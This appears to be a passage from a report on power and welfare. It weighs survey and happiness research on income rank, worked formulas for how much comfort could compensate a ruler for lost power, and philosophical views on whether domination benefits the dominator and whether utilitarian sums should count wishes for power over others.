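Choosing World A also doesn't prove that a person values rank for its own sake. Someone with less money than everyone else may lose out to them when competing for a good neighbourhood or a job, even if shop prices are the same, and they may treat her worse. She could want a higher relative income for these reasons, without envy. Because the survey offered only two worlds, a person who merely hated being behind had to choose the one in which she was ahead. An option with equal incomes would have distinguished her from someone who wanted to be superior.

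*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* goes further and rejects the conclusion that people prefer a high relative income to a high real one. Its analysis of many such surveys indicates that the answers depend on how researchers design the questions and how much respondents know. It also argues that people's actual choices show an interest in real income. This is a serious problem for the 48% figure, since respondents gave up nothing by ticking a box. But actual choices are also hard to interpret. For example, a worker who moves to a richer city for higher pay may lose rank among her neighbours but gain it among her old friends.

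### Studies of income rank, respect and power

Researchers can also estimate the value of rank by comparing how satisfied people are with their lives. They work out how much extra income goes with the same rise in satisfaction as a gain in rank, so nobody has to imagine a trade.

Erzo Luttmer (2005) matched survey data on Americans' well-being with the average earnings in the areas where they lived. Among people with the same income, those with richer neighbours were less happy. A rise in the neighbours' earnings had roughly the same effect as an equally large fall in a person's own income. Taken literally, this means an equal pay rise for everyone in an area would leave them about as happy as before. Luttmer followed the same people over time and concluded that neither their choice of where to live nor changes in what they meant by happiness explained the result.

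Luttmer compared people's incomes with a local average, which only approximates rank. Christopher Boyce, Gordon Brown and Simon Moore (2010) used rank itself. In data on about 12,000 British adults, they found that a person's income rank within a comparison group predicted life satisfaction, and that income in pounds had no effect once they accounted for rank. The sociologist Alderson likewise finds that the effect of income on well-being in the United States is largely relative. If so, people are on a "positional treadmill", in which each has to earn more just to keep their place.

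Respect may matter more than income. Cameron Anderson and colleagues (2012) had members of student groups rate one another's standing and found that respect and admiration from peers predicted well-being better than socioeconomic status did. They also followed business students from before graduation until nine months after it, and the students' well-being rose or fell with the respect they had from people around them. This respect is prestige in the sense used in the pride research, since peers give it freely. A sense of power in personal relationships and a sense of acceptance each accounted for part of the link between respect and well-being.

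Yona Kifer and colleagues (2013) found in four surveys, about life in general, work, romance and friendship, that people who felt more powerful reported higher well-being. In an experiment, people the researchers had made to feel powerful also reported higher well-being. But a general feeling of power includes both power over others and control over one's own life, and Kim and May found that these can be almost unrelated.

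The best evidence on how people trade off power or rank against money concerns income rank, while studies of felt power don't estimate this trade-off. A ruler who lost his subjects and won the respect of his new neighbours might recover much of what the study of peer standing measured, but that would not help him if he wants to be obeyed.

### How much comfort makes up for lost power?

A worked example with invented numbers shows what evidence about the trade would have to settle. Let *r* be a person's power over others, from 0 for an ordinary citizen to 1 for an absolute ruler. Let *c* be the person's creature comforts, with 1 as a bare but tolerable standard of living. Suppose first that welfare follows a logarithmic formula:

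*w* = ln(*c*) + 2*r*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises by the same amount every time comfort doubles. If the ruler falls from *r* = 1 to *r* = 0.5, he loses 2 × 0.5 = 1 unit of welfare. To get it back, he needs *e* (about 2.7) times as much comfort, because ln(*e*) = 1. If he loses all his power, he loses 2 units and needs about 7.4 times as much comfort to make up for it. These factors are the same whether he starts rich or poor.

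Now suppose that the value of comfort has a ceiling:

*w* = (1 − 1/*c*) + 2*r*

A person with *c* = 10 gets 0.9 units of welfare from comfort. More comfort can bring this closer to 1 but never all the way, so his gain is always less than 0.1. A fall in power of 0.05 lowers his welfare by 0.1, so no amount of comfort can make up for a fall of 0.05 or more.

| Fall in power | Logarithmic formula, any starting point | Ceiling, starting at *c* = 2 | Ceiling, starting at *c* = 10 |
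|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | comfort × 1.08 | comfort × 1.19 | comfort × 5 |
| 0.05 | comfort × 1.11 | comfort × 1.25 | impossible |
| 0.2 | comfort × 1.5 | comfort × 5 | impossible |
| 0.5 | comfort × 2.7 | impossible | impossible |
| 1 | comfort × 7.4 | impossible | impossible |

If the value of comfort has a ceiling, a ruler will give up some power for more comfort when he is poor, but hardly any when he is rich. Kim Jong Il's willingness to make that trade would therefore depend on whether he already had luxuries such as good cognac. A ceiling also fits Smith's expectation that people would want more slaves as they grew richer, since each further comfort would be worth less to them while mastery would be worth just as much.

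The multiplier of 2 on power is arbitrary. The choice between Solnick and Hemenway's two worlds gives a rough sense of scale if *r* stands for income rank. Under the logarithmic formula, doubling comfort is worth ln(2), or about 0.69 units, so a person who turns down the doubled income must value the difference in rank at more than that. The survey cannot show how much more, and it gives no figure for power.

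Both formulas also assume that each additional unit of power is worth the same. If most of the pleasure comes from having some power over others and little from having more, a ruler could lose half his power and hardly mind, so the ceiling would matter much less.

### Does the value of comfort have a ceiling?

Economists often describe the declining value of extra income with one number, *η* (eta), and it decides whether there is a ceiling. The value of comfort is

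*u*(*c*) = (1 − *c*^(1 − *η*)) / (*η* − 1)

When *η* is 2, this equals the 1 − 1/*c* in the ceiling formula. As *η* approaches 1, it approaches ln(*c*). When *η* is above 1, the value of comfort never exceeds 1/(*η* − 1), but at 1 or below it has no limit.

Estimates fall both above and below 1. Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell (2008) estimated 1.26 from happiness surveys covering more than 50 countries, with results from individual surveys ranging from 1.19 to 1.34. Raj Chetty (2006) based his estimates on how people change their working hours when their pay changes. They ranged from 0.15 to 1.78, with an average of 0.71.

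An *η* of 1.26 implies a ceiling, but a distant one. To be compensated for losing half his power, a person at *c* = 10 would need about 12 times the comfort, compared with 2.7 times under the logarithmic formula. If he lost all of it, he would need about 76,000 times. AI-driven growth might supply a 12-fold increase, but a 76,000-fold increase is probably too much to hope for. Whether abundance could in practice compensate a ruler therefore depends on a small difference in *η*, which no survey can measure precisely.

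Studies that test directly whether happiness stops rising above a certain income have also disagreed. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton (2010) found that Americans' daily mood stopped improving with income at about $75,000 a year, although their overall evaluation of their lives kept rising. Matthew Killingsworth (2021), who asked working Americans about their feelings at random moments through their phones, found no plateau in either measure. In 2023 Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the data with Barbara Mellers and concluded that happiness levelled off only among roughly the least happy fifth of people and kept rising with income for the rest.

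That favours the logarithmic formula over the range of incomes in the data, which goes up to hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. It is weak evidence about someone a thousand times richer. Income also buys rank as well as comfort. If Luttmer and Boyce and his colleagues are right, much of the extra happiness of people on $400,000 comes from being ahead of people on $100,000, and it would disappear if everyone had $400,000. There could then be a limit to the happiness that comfort alone brings, even if happiness keeps rising with income.

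Comparing whole countries over time should help separate the effect of comfort from that of rank, because economic growth can make everyone more comfortable but cannot raise everyone's rank. Richard Easterlin argued in 1974 that Americans had grown much richer since the Second World War without growing happier, which suggests that extra comfort had stopped mattering much. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008) used far more data and found that average well-being tends to rise as countries grow richer. The United States was still an exception in their data, where happiness did not rise over several decades.

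None of these studies covers goods that do not exist yet. People may well stop wanting more of the same comforts at some point, since nobody wants a hundred oranges a day. But Louis XIV could not have bought antibiotics for his children at any price, and they would have been enormously valuable to him. The doubter on LessWrong had new goods of this kind in mind when he mentioned immortality and deeper insight.

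A longer life affects the calculation differently from extra comfort, because it adds years. Suppose the ceiling formula gives welfare per year and the ruler would have 30 more years on the throne at *c* = 10. Each year is worth 0.9 + 2 = 2.9 units, which makes 87 in all. As an ordinary citizen of a very rich future he would get just under 1 unit a year, so he would be better off if he lived there for about 90 years or more. Enough extra years can therefore compensate him for losing the throne, even though no amount of extra comfort could do so within a single year. But if each year without subjects is worth less than nothing to him, a longer life makes the offer worse.

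## Is having power over others good for the person who has it?

The formulas in the worked example rest on the assumption that power raises the ruler's welfare. The ruler's refusal to leave his throne does not prove this, as the case of Parfit's addict shows.

The most favourable case for the assumption that power benefits its holder is a ruler who enjoys ruling, has the power he wants, and would still want it if he knew every relevant fact about his own life and the alternatives. Even then, whether ruling benefits him depends on which theory of welfare is correct.

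A ruler could benefit from power and still be better off without it, just as a smoker benefits from the pleasure of smoking but would usually do better to stop. Law (2008), in *Evil Pleasure is Good for You!*, proposes a test for whether something is of any benefit at all. The test compares two people whose lives are the same except that only one of them has the thing. If that person is better off, the thing contributes to welfare. By this test, even the pleasure of throwing a ball of paper into a bin makes a life slightly better. To test power, we would compare the ruler with a man who has the same health, house and income but whom nobody obeys.

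### Pleasure in power and pleasure in cruelty

Jeremy Bentham included the pleasures of power in a list of fourteen simple pleasures in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). The pleasures of power come from a man's belief that he can get people to serve him through their hopes and fears. Because belief is enough, a ruler whose officials quietly ignore his orders has the same pleasure as one whose officials obey. Bentham also described a pain of regret, which comes from remembering a pleasure that seems unlikely to return. The ruler would probably feel this pain in the rich future. Bentham thought people enjoy chess partly because they associate it with power, so playing it might give the ruler some relief.

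Bentham listed the pleasures of power separately from the pleasures of malevolence, which come from seeing pain that someone else seems to suffer. He called the pleasures of malevolence "extra-regarding" because they presuppose another person's pain, and classed the pleasures of power as "self-regarding" because they do not. A ruler can therefore enjoy obedience without enjoying anyone's suffering. This fits the experiments on power and spite, in which many people paid to decide a stranger's earnings and then raised them.

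In the chapter *Of Motives*, Bentham argued that pleasure, whatever its kind, is the only thing good in itself. He thought that even the pleasure a cruel man takes in his enemy's pain is as good as any other pleasure of the same intensity, before any bad consequences arrive. He expected such a pleasure to be "impure", meaning mixed with pain or followed by it. On his view, a ruler's enjoyment of his power benefits him, including any cruel part of it.

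Many philosophers deny that pleasure in cruelty is good. G. E. Moore argued in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that cruelty is bad in itself as well as in its effects. He imagined a universe that contained only minds absorbed in cruelty, and judged it far worse than no universe at all. A hedonist may answer that the victims' pain is what appals us. Moore replied that if the amount of pain stays the same, the situation gets worse as the onlooker's delight grows. He also thought cruelty just as odious when the cruel person only imagines the pain.

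Fletcher (2008), in *The Consistency of Qualitative Hedonism*, defends the hedonist by asking what else might affect our judgement of such cases. He compares two outcomes in which X tortures Y and Y suffers 100 units of pain. In one of them X feels nothing, and in the other X gets 50 units of pleasure. Most people find it hard to call the second outcome better, but Fletcher thinks several things mislead them:

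- They may be judging the act, which is wrong in both cases, when the only difference between the cases is the pleasure.
- They may assume that Y suffers more on seeing that X enjoys it, although the example rules this out.
- They may be reacting to X's character, since a person who enjoys torture is likely to hurt others later.
- They may object to the pointlessness of the pain.

To remove these distractions, Fletcher imagines a dentist who must perform a painful extraction, does it as gently as possible and secretly enjoys the patient's pain. Fletcher finds it much less obvious that this pleasure is worthless. Law describes a similar case, in which a superhero hurts criminals no more than he has to and enjoys it. But Law finds it counterintuitive that the enjoyment makes the world better. Both philosophers are sympathetic to the view that cruel pleasure has value, yet they react very differently,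 so intuition about these cases is a weak guide.

Moore and Fletcher are arguing about how good an outcome is. A person could agree with Moore that the torturer's delight makes the world worse and still think that it makes the torturer better off. Law argues that it does make him better off. He imagines a public torture session and two sadists, one who watches with pleasure and one who walks past without noticing it. Their characters are equally bad, and both lack the happiness that a kinder person can find in other people. The only difference is that the first sadist feels pleasure, and Law sees no reason to deny that this makes him better off.

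Someone might object that watching makes the first man crueller, and so less happy later. Law replies that one more session makes no difference if both men are already as hardened as they can be. The ruler has been in power for decades, so another year will probably not change his character much either.

Geoffrey Scarre's argument, as Law reports it, is more ambitious. It holds that enjoying hurting others cannot add to a person's well-being, because well-being requires self-respect, self-respect requires respect for others, and a person who enjoys hurting others does not respect them. The argument would also apply to the ruler if ruling people against their will means failing to respect them. But Law points out that a racist can respect himself for his honesty in business and his kindness to his family. Respecting everyone might deepen his self-respect, but he already has some. Even if Scarre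 were right about self-respect, the ruler could still gain something by ruling, despite what he loses.

Law's last argument is less convincing. He says a cruel pleasure feels much like any other, so anyone who denies that it is a benefit must explain the difference. But people who would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine already think more matters than how an experience feels. Robert Adams, for example, holds that a good life consists in enjoying what is excellent, and Fred Feldman has sketched a form of hedonism in which a pleasure counts for more when its object deserves to be enjoyed. On both views, the value of the ruler's enjoyment depends on whether ruling is worth enjoying.

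### Is the wish to rule about the ruler's own life?

On the simplest desire theory, the ruler benefits because he has what he wants. But people want many things that seem to have nothing to do with their own welfare. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger on a train who appears to have a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never hears of it. On the simplest theory, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which is hard to believe. Philosophers call this the scope problem, because the theory counts too many desires.

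The same objection may seem to apply to the wish to rule, since that is also a wish about what happens to other people. Mark Overvold proposed a test in 1980 that would help to decide. He was concerned that if whatever a person most wants is automatically good for him, then a man who gives his life for others because he most wants to has sacrificed nothing. Overvold therefore counted a desire only if the person must exist at a given time for it to come true at that time. This test excludes Parfit's wish, because the stranger could recover after Parfit's death, but includes the ruler's wish to govern, because he cannot govern anyone after his own death.

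Von Kriegstein (2018), in *Scales for Scope*, explains why Overvold's test excludes both too much and too little. An author may want readers to appreciate her books. They could do so after her death, so the test excludes her wish even if she lives to enjoy the praise. But it admits a wish to live in a universe with an even number of stars, because nobody can live in a universe without existing. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the ruler's wish matters to his welfare.

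Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, suggests that getting what you want is good for you only if you want it for your own sake. A father may want his daughter to win a prize for her sake or for his own. The father, the prize and the strength of his wish may be the same in both cases, so Barrett concludes that desires have a further feature, which he calls a target: the person for whose sake someone wants the outcome.

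The table applies both tests to wishes the ruler might have.

| The ruler wants | Counts for Overvold? | Counts for Barrett? |
|---|---|---|
| to decide how his people live, because he loves deciding | Yes | Yes |
| to stay in office because he thinks the country needs him | Yes | No |
| his people to obey his laws after his death, as a monument to himself | No | Possibly |
| a stranger to recover, for the stranger's sake | No | No |

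The tests differ most in the second row. A ruler who stays in power only out of duty seems to be making a sacrifice, and Barrett's test, unlike Overvold's, counts this as a sacrifice. The result in the third row depends on whether a person can benefit from something that happens after he dies, a question Barrett leaves open.

Parents are a difficult case for Barrett's test. Von Kriegstein notes that they seem to benefit when their children prosper, even if they want this for the children's sake. Barrett answers that people in close relationships come to want such things for their own sake as well as the other person's. If so, a ruler who loves his people may also benefit when they prosper, but he could get that benefit without commanding them.

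Von Kriegstein prefers a scale to a sharp line. The more pleasure or commitment a desire involves, the more its fulfilment matters to the person's welfare, so a passing wish about a stranger ranks at the bottom. The invented ruler would rank near the top, because he has given up his health and perhaps decades of life for his throne.

All these proposals therefore count fulfilling a wish to rule for its own sake as good for the person who has it, at least in the case of this ruler. They give less support to counting each subject's obedience as a benefit to him. Suppose a schoolteacher in a remote province changes her textbooks on the ruler's order, but he has forgotten giving it and never hears that she obeyed. Her obedience seems to do him about as much good as the stranger's recovery does Parfit. If so, his benefit does not grow in proportion to the number of people he rules, although each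 of them may lose something by obeying.

### Would he still want power if he knew everything?

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi held that a person's true interests depend on his informed preferences, meaning what he would prefer if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. A patient with pneumonia may ask for a useless medicine because he thinks it works. His informed preference is for the medicine that would cure him.

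Perhaps the ruler's love of power would turn out to be a mistake of the same kind. Harsanyi thought people share much the same basic desires, and he listed material comfort, security, health, suitable work, love, friendship, children, knowledge, beauty and accomplishment. His list also includes freedom to control one's own life, but not control over other people. This is slight evidence, because he offered the items as examples and elsewhere in the same work mentions social status among the things people want.

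Harsanyi also explained how people come to want the wrong things. Something that a person first values as a means can become an end in itself, a process he called transmutation. He thought it leads some people to centre their lives on money or status, against their own informed preferences. The same may have happened to the ruler if he first took power to protect his family and only later came to love it. But transmutation can also improve a life, as in Harsanyi's other examples of an engineering student who learns mathematics for his calculations and comes to love it, and a lonely man who looks for friends out of self-interest and comes to care about them. So the history of a desire cannot show that it is mistaken.

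A ruler may not know how his subjects live or what they say about him at home. One who believes that they are grateful might no longer want to rule if he learned that they are terrified. But a sadist knows that his victims suffer, and more detail might please him. If a ruler is mistaken about nothing important, Harsanyi's theory gives no ground for saying that his preference for power is against his interests. Harsanyi makes the same point about a gifted young man who chooses history over mathematics. An observer can say that he has misjudged his abilities or his chances of a job, but not that he should have chosen mathematics because it is a higher pursuit.

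The theory also does not imply that everyone's informed preferences would agree. Correct information is the same for everybody, so any remaining differences must come from people's innate drives, experience and social influences. Harsanyi thought that innate drives probably differed little between people, but that experience and social influences could differ a lot. For example, a man who grew up expecting to rule might still want to, whatever he learned.

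To be fully informed about life as an ordinary citizen, the ruler has to know what it would be like once he was used to it. Harsanyi says that a person may have an informed preference for eating caviar with a trained palate but none for eating it with an untrained one. The ruler may have an untrained palate for equality. He would probably dislike his first months as an ordinary citizen, but he might come to enjoy having neighbours who speak frankly to him.

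Harsanyi suggests that we can learn about someone's informed preferences from other people who know both options. Few people have both ruled and lived quietly afterwards. According to an ancient story, the Roman emperor Diocletian, who abdicated in 305, refused an invitation to return to power and said that his friends would understand if they could see his vegetables. Napoleon spent less than a year on Elba before he sailed back to France to retake his throne. Neither case is a clear comparison of the two lives, because Diocletian had been seriously ill, and Napoleon still ruled a small island and had reason to fear that his enemies would send him somewhere worse. Still, the two cases suggest that people who have experienced both lives may not prefer the same one.

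### Can ruling be an achievement?

Harsanyi's list of basic desires expands Parfit's list of good things. The philosopher Tim Scanlon calls such things substantive goods and holds that people want them because they are good, whereas Harsanyi thought they are good for people because people want them. If Scanlon is right, the ruler's wish for power does not make power good for him, however well informed the wish is. Power would be good for him only if it were itself on the list or brought him something that is.

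The most likely way for power to benefit the person who has it is through accomplishment. In her 2015 book on achievement, Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as the product of a difficult process carried out competently. Ending a famine or keeping peace between hostile regions would qualify, and a ruler may need authority over many people to do either. Inheriting an obedient country takes no effort, so it would not count, and the same may be true of much of what a ruler enjoys.

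Even when a powerful person achieves something, power is usually only a means to it. A conductor directs musicians through a difficult symphony, and they follow her because they want the performance to succeed. Her achievement would be no greater if she owned the orchestra and the musicians could not leave. Aristotle saw nothing grand in commanding slaves and thought it nobler to rule free people, because rule is better when the people under it are better.

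The hard case is a ruler whose achievement is dominating others. He may have outwitted clever rivals and spent thirty years building a secret police from nothing. This was difficult, and he did it competently. Some objectivists will say that he has achieved something terrible, but is still better off to the extent that it is an achievement. Others will agree with Adams that only excellent things enrich a life. Objective list theorists have to decide such cases one by one, because they can't settle them by appealing to the general idea of achievement.

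Agency is attractive mostly because it gives people control over their own lives, and the ruler would have at least as much of that control in the rich future. Commanding an army also adds to a man's agency, since he can do more with it than without it. But to put power over others on the list as well, an objectivist would need a separate reason to think that running other people's lives makes one's own life better.

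### Can a master get recognition from a servant?

G. W. F. Hegel gave the best-known argument that mastery disappoints the master, in *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). He held that a person becomes fully certain of himself as a free being only when another free being recognizes him as one. In his story, two people meet and each demands recognition from the other. They fight, and each risks his life to show that he cares about more than staying alive. If one died, the survivor would have nobody to recognize him. Instead, one gives in because he fears death and becomes the other's servant.

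The master now has recognition, but from someone he regards as little more than a tool. He cannot take the servant's view of him seriously, so he cannot get from it the certainty he fought for. The servant does better in the long run, because he shapes things through his work and comes to see his own mind in them. Alexandre Kojève, who lectured on the book in Paris in the 1930s, described the master's position as a dead end.

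Hegel told the story to explain how self-consciousness develops, not as a theory of welfare. To apply it to the ruler, we need to assume that recognition is good for a person, and that it is worth having only from someone whose judgement he respects and who could have withheld it. Both assumptions are plausible. The study of student groups and business graduates supports the first, since it found that the respect of peers predicted well-being better than income did. An example supports the second. A singer who employs her whole audience learns little from their applause, because they may not feel free to withhold it.

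But, as the sociologist Orlando Patterson objected in *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), slaveholders got the recognition they needed from other free people, including other slaveholders. Neighbouring heads of state may likewise respect the invented ruler, and may do so because he commands millions of people whose opinions he ignores.

The argument has even less force against a ruler who wants only obedience. According to Suetonius, the emperor Caligula liked to quote a line from an old tragedy, "Let them hate me, so long as they fear me." A man who really feels this way gets what he wants when people obey him out of fear, and he loses nothing if they think badly of him. The experiments suggest that such a motive exists. Gidseg's subjects bought about as much power when their partner did not know about it as when the partner did, so they can't have been paying for the partner's recognition.

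A Hegelian could ask why Caligula wanted human subjects, since machines could get things done just as well. If machines would not satisfy him, then he wants other minds to submit to his, and he depends on their being minds. This is a perceptive reply, but it does not show that he must fail to get what he wants. He can want a person with a will of her own to give way to him, and she can do so. Her submission shows that he is stronger, and he may not care whether she thinks he deserves it.

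The Hegelian can also say that recognition from equals is good for the ruler whether he wants it or not. That may be true on an objective list theory, and the rich future would then offer him something important that ruling cannot. But he could lack this good and still benefit from having power, just as a rich man without friends still benefits from his dinner.

### The master's dependence

Jean-Jacques Rousseau also thought masters deceived themselves, but for a different reason. In the opening chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), he wrote that a man who thinks himself the master of others is a greater slave than they are. In *Emile*, published the same year, he explained that a ruler who governs through people's opinions has to adapt to those opinions. He repeated a joke by the Athenian leader Themistocles, who called his small son the most powerful person in Greece because the boy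 governed his mother, she governed Themistocles, he governed the Athenians, and they governed the Greeks.

This argument applies to a ruler who cares only about obedience, because he still needs people to obey him. He has to keep his generals content and worry about which of them is plotting. Rousseau thought that depending on things leaves a person free, since nature has no will, but that depending on other people corrupts both master and slave. If independence is a large part of a good life, the ruler gives up something valuable to have power.

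Rousseau nevertheless exaggerated. The ruler depends on his cook, but the cook depends on him for her life, and most people would rather be the ruler. A ruler's dependence also varies. One with loyal troops and full granaries has less to fear than one who owes his army a year's pay. Rousseau identified a drawback of power, sometimes a very serious one, but the benefits can outweigh it.

### Nietzsche's defence of rank

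Friedrich Nietzsche denied that the master needs anyone's approval. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he described a noble type of person who decides for himself what is valuable and finds it hard to understand why anyone would seek the good opinion of others. He claimed that every improvement in the human type had come from aristocratic societies, which believed in a long ladder of rank and needed slavery in some form. He thought that looking down on others gave the nobles a "pathos of distance", which led them to strive for higher states within themselves. In *The Antichrist* (written in 1888), he defined happiness as the feeling that power is growing and that one is overcoming a resistance.

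If Nietzsche is right, Hegel's master fails only because he shares the servant's need for approval. But Nietzsche's views give the invented ruler only limited support. He was interested in a few exceptional people and what they might create, and he despised the pursuit of well-being, so he was not claiming that every petty dictator is better off for having subjects. If happiness lies in overcoming resistance, a ruler whose people obey without resisting has little of it. Nietzsche also greatly admired Goethe, who ruled almost nobody and, by Nietzsche's account, exercised power mainly over himself.

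Scholars disagree about how much Nietzsche's will to power has to do with other people. If he valued self-mastery and overcoming obstacles above all, the ruler could find plenty of both in the rich future. If he thought a great life needs other people below it, he gave little argument for this beyond his reading of history. Someone could accept that reading and still think the nobles would have been better off with rivals than with slaves. In *The Gay Science* (1882), he wrote that people exercise power by helping others as well as by hurting them, and that needing to hurt them is a sign of lacking power. On that view, the cruel ruler is a poor example of what Nietzsche admired.

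### A benefit to the ruler and a good for the world

On a hedonist theory, a ruler benefits from his power if he enjoys it. On a desire theory, he benefits if he wants it for his own sake and would still want it if fully informed. On an objective list theory, the power itself may be worth nothing, but most lists include enjoyment or accomplishment, and he may have some of each. It is therefore hard to argue that power does him no good, and much easier to argue that he would be better off with friends, equals and a working hospital.

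None of these theories settles what anyone else should do about the ruler's benefit. Fletcher points out that hedonism by itself implies nothing about which acts are right. Someone could consistently believe that pleasure is the only good and that nobody may violate another person's rights in order to produce it. Someone who is a hedonist only about welfare can also hold that the ruler's cruel pleasure makes the world worse even though it is good for him.

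Harsanyi's desire theory uses informed preferences to define how well off a person is, but excludes some of them, including preferences about other people's lives, from the total that society should try to increase. An objective list theorist can similarly accept that the founder of the secret police has achieved something but deny that this gives him any claim on the people he used.

Law thinks that much of the hostility to utilitarianism comes from its giving any weight at all to a torturer's pleasure. Critics object to this even though they know that the victim's pain will nearly always outweigh that pleasure and that a utilitarian will condemn the torture.

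## Should the wish for power count when everyone's welfare is added up?

The simplest way to deal with the wish for power is to treat it as utilitarians treat a torturer's pleasure. Every gain in welfare counts toward the social total, whatever its source, and other people's losses outweigh the objectionable gains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler gains 10 units of welfare from his position and each of his 100 subjects loses 1. The total falls by 90, so a utilitarian wants him out of office without having to decide whether his gain should count.

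The philosopher R. M. Hare argued for counting every preference. In a reply to J. L. Mackie in *Utility and Rights* (Frey, 1984), he claimed that to make a moral judgement is to prescribe what should happen in every situation of the same kind, whichever role the person judging has in it. She must therefore imagine being each of the people affected in turn. If she fully understood what it is like to burn at the stake, she would want to escape as much as the victim does. Likewise, if she fully understood what it is like to be the ruler, she would want his throne as much as he does. She must give equally strong preferences equal weight, and she may not exclude one because she dislikes what it is for.

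### When many people dominate one

Suppose that 100 villagers keep one servant, who must do whatever any of them orders. Each villager gains 1 unit from commanding her, and she loses 50. The total rises by 50, so a utilitarian who counts everything has to approve. If *n* people gain *g* each and *m* people lose *l* each, the total rises whenever *n* × *g* is greater than *m* × *l*. With enough villagers, the total rises however little each enjoys being master and however much the servant suffers. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses a similar example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable and would like to remove it.

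In his essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), Hare accepted that if a Nazi's wish to be rid of Jews were intense enough to outweigh all their suffering, it ought to be satisfied. But he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had a wish that intense, and he expected such cases almost never to occur. The victims' suffering is normally greater than the sadists' pleasure. Sadists can often find substitute pleasures or even a cure, and indulging them does enormous further damage. The villagers might get some of the same pleasure from chess, as Bentham suggested, and their neighbours might start to fear being next.

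Hare also offered an explanation for why the village horrifies us even when it maximizes welfare. Ordinary people need simple principles that they can teach their children and apply under stress, and Hare imagined an archangel with complete knowledge choosing them. The archangel would weigh everyone's preferences equally, but would teach people firm rules, because people who calculated case by case would lack information and deceive themselves in their own favour. Hare thought our horror at the village comes from such rules. They suit the cases that people actually meet, so he thought they were no guide to an invented case in which domination really does maximize welfare.

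Chang replies that Hare shows only that our intuitions could be mistaken in unusual cases, not that they are mistaken in this one. Someone who knows all the facts and has time to think about the village may still conclude that the villagers' enjoyment is no reason to keep the servant. Chang also argues that the difficult cases need not be unusual. If the majority is large, even mild prejudices could decide a close question about immigration or segregation.

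The economist Ng is also a utilitarian, but in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism* (1990) he rejects Hare's defence. He says that ultimate moral principles must hold in all conceivable circumstances, so nobody can dismiss a counterexample for being hypothetical. He is arguing against people who believe in basic rights, but the same standard applies to his own theory.

Hare's defence relies on the ignorance and bias of the people doing the calculating, so it would also help least with a very capable AI, where the report's question matters most. An AI that could predict consequences very well would be more like the archangel, who follows the total even in strange cases. If its designers wanted it to free the servant whatever the result, they would have to change what goes into the total or add a rule that overrides it.

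### Can a different formula protect the servant?

Perhaps the problem is using a plain sum. Adding up the square roots or logarithms of people's welfare instead gives more weight to changes in the welfare of people who are badly off. Another option is to give less weight to the pleasure of domination. The table shows how many villagers are needed for the total to rise under each method if everyone starts with a welfare of 60, each villager rises to 61 and the servant falls to 10.

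| Method | Villagers needed |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | 51 |
| Sum of square roots | 72 |
| Sum of logarithms | 109 |
| Plain sum, villagers' gain at half weight | 101 |
| Plain sum, villagers' gain at a tenth of its weight | 501 |
| Plain sum, villagers' gain ignored | No number is enough |

Giving extra weight to the badly off and discounting gains from power over others both make the servant safer, but the total gains of a large enough village can still outweigh her loss. Chang therefore argues that a liberal theory must ignore such gains completely, because with any smaller discount, a high enough ratio of persecutors to victims would still justify genocide.

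A rule that considers only the worst-off person would protect the servant too, but Ng shows that it can also require large losses for others in exchange for a small gain to that person. He imagines a mother of five who can stay at home or take her neediest child to a mountain resort. If she stays, four of the children have a welfare of 900 and the neediest has 8. If she leaves, the four fall to 10 and the neediest rises to 9. Under the rule she should go, because the lowest welfare would be 9 instead of 8.

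Chang also discusses a deeper objection to all these formulas, from the economist Amartya Sen. In one society, the government taxes a rich person to help a poor one. In another, it lets the poor person torture the rich one, and the poor person enjoys it. Suppose the poor person's gain is the same in both societies, and so is the rich person's loss. Any formula that uses only people's levels of welfare must rank the two societies equally. Anyone who thinks the second is worse must also take into account where the gain came from.

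### Wishes that come from hostility

In his essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Harsanyi left preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the total, even those a fully informed person would still have. He argued that what we owe other people rests on general goodwill and human sympathy. My goodwill towards X, however great, cannot oblige me to help him hurt Y out of malice. Harsanyi wrote that the malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality".

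Harsanyi's two arguments for the utilitarian total do not lead to this conclusion, although it sounds like a consequence of utilitarianism. In one of them, a person chooses between societies as if he had an equal chance of being anyone in the one he picks. In the village with the servant, he would have 100 chances in 101 of gaining 1 unit and one chance of losing 50. His average gain would be about half a unit, so he should choose that village. The philosopher Eric Rakowski therefore objects that utilitarians who ignore people's preferences about others abandon the idea behind their theory. Chang replies that utilitarianism can start from a different idea, that of an observer who has equal concern and respect for everyone.

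Harsanyi's other argument is a mathematical proof. He assumes that individuals and the person making the moral judgement choose consistently under uncertainty, that the judge respects any preference everyone shares, and that the judge treats all individuals alike. He then derives a sum in which each person's utility has equal weight. The proof shows how to combine people's utilities, but not which of their wishes the utilities should reflect, so malice counts in the sum unless Harsanyi excludes malicious wishes before the proof begins.

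So the exclusion is an addition to the theory and needs its own support. Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill gives it some, but less than he needs. I can refuse to help X hurt Y because Y's pain matters more to me than X's pleasure, while still giving X's pleasure some weight. Suppose a storm destroys Y's house, nobody could have prevented it, and X is delighted. Someone who wishes X well might think that at least X got some pleasure from it. A defender of Harsanyi can answer that sympathy means sharing people's concerns, not just wanting them to have pleasant feelings, and that nobody can share X's delight at Y's loss and be sorry for Y at the same time.

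Harsanyi admitted that he had no general test. He mentioned Leonard Nelson, an earlier German philosopher who wanted to respect only people's legitimate interests but never defined them clearly. Harsanyi said that a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward. Without one, it is hard to extend his list of four hostile motives to other motives.

The wish for power is not on the list and is often unlike the motives that are. Gidseg's results suggest that people can want power without wanting to hurt anyone, and the villagers may enjoy giving orders while wishing the servant no harm. Harsanyi's rule would then count all 100 units of their enjoyment. It could even exclude the servant's anger at being ruled as "resentment", which would favour the villagers further.

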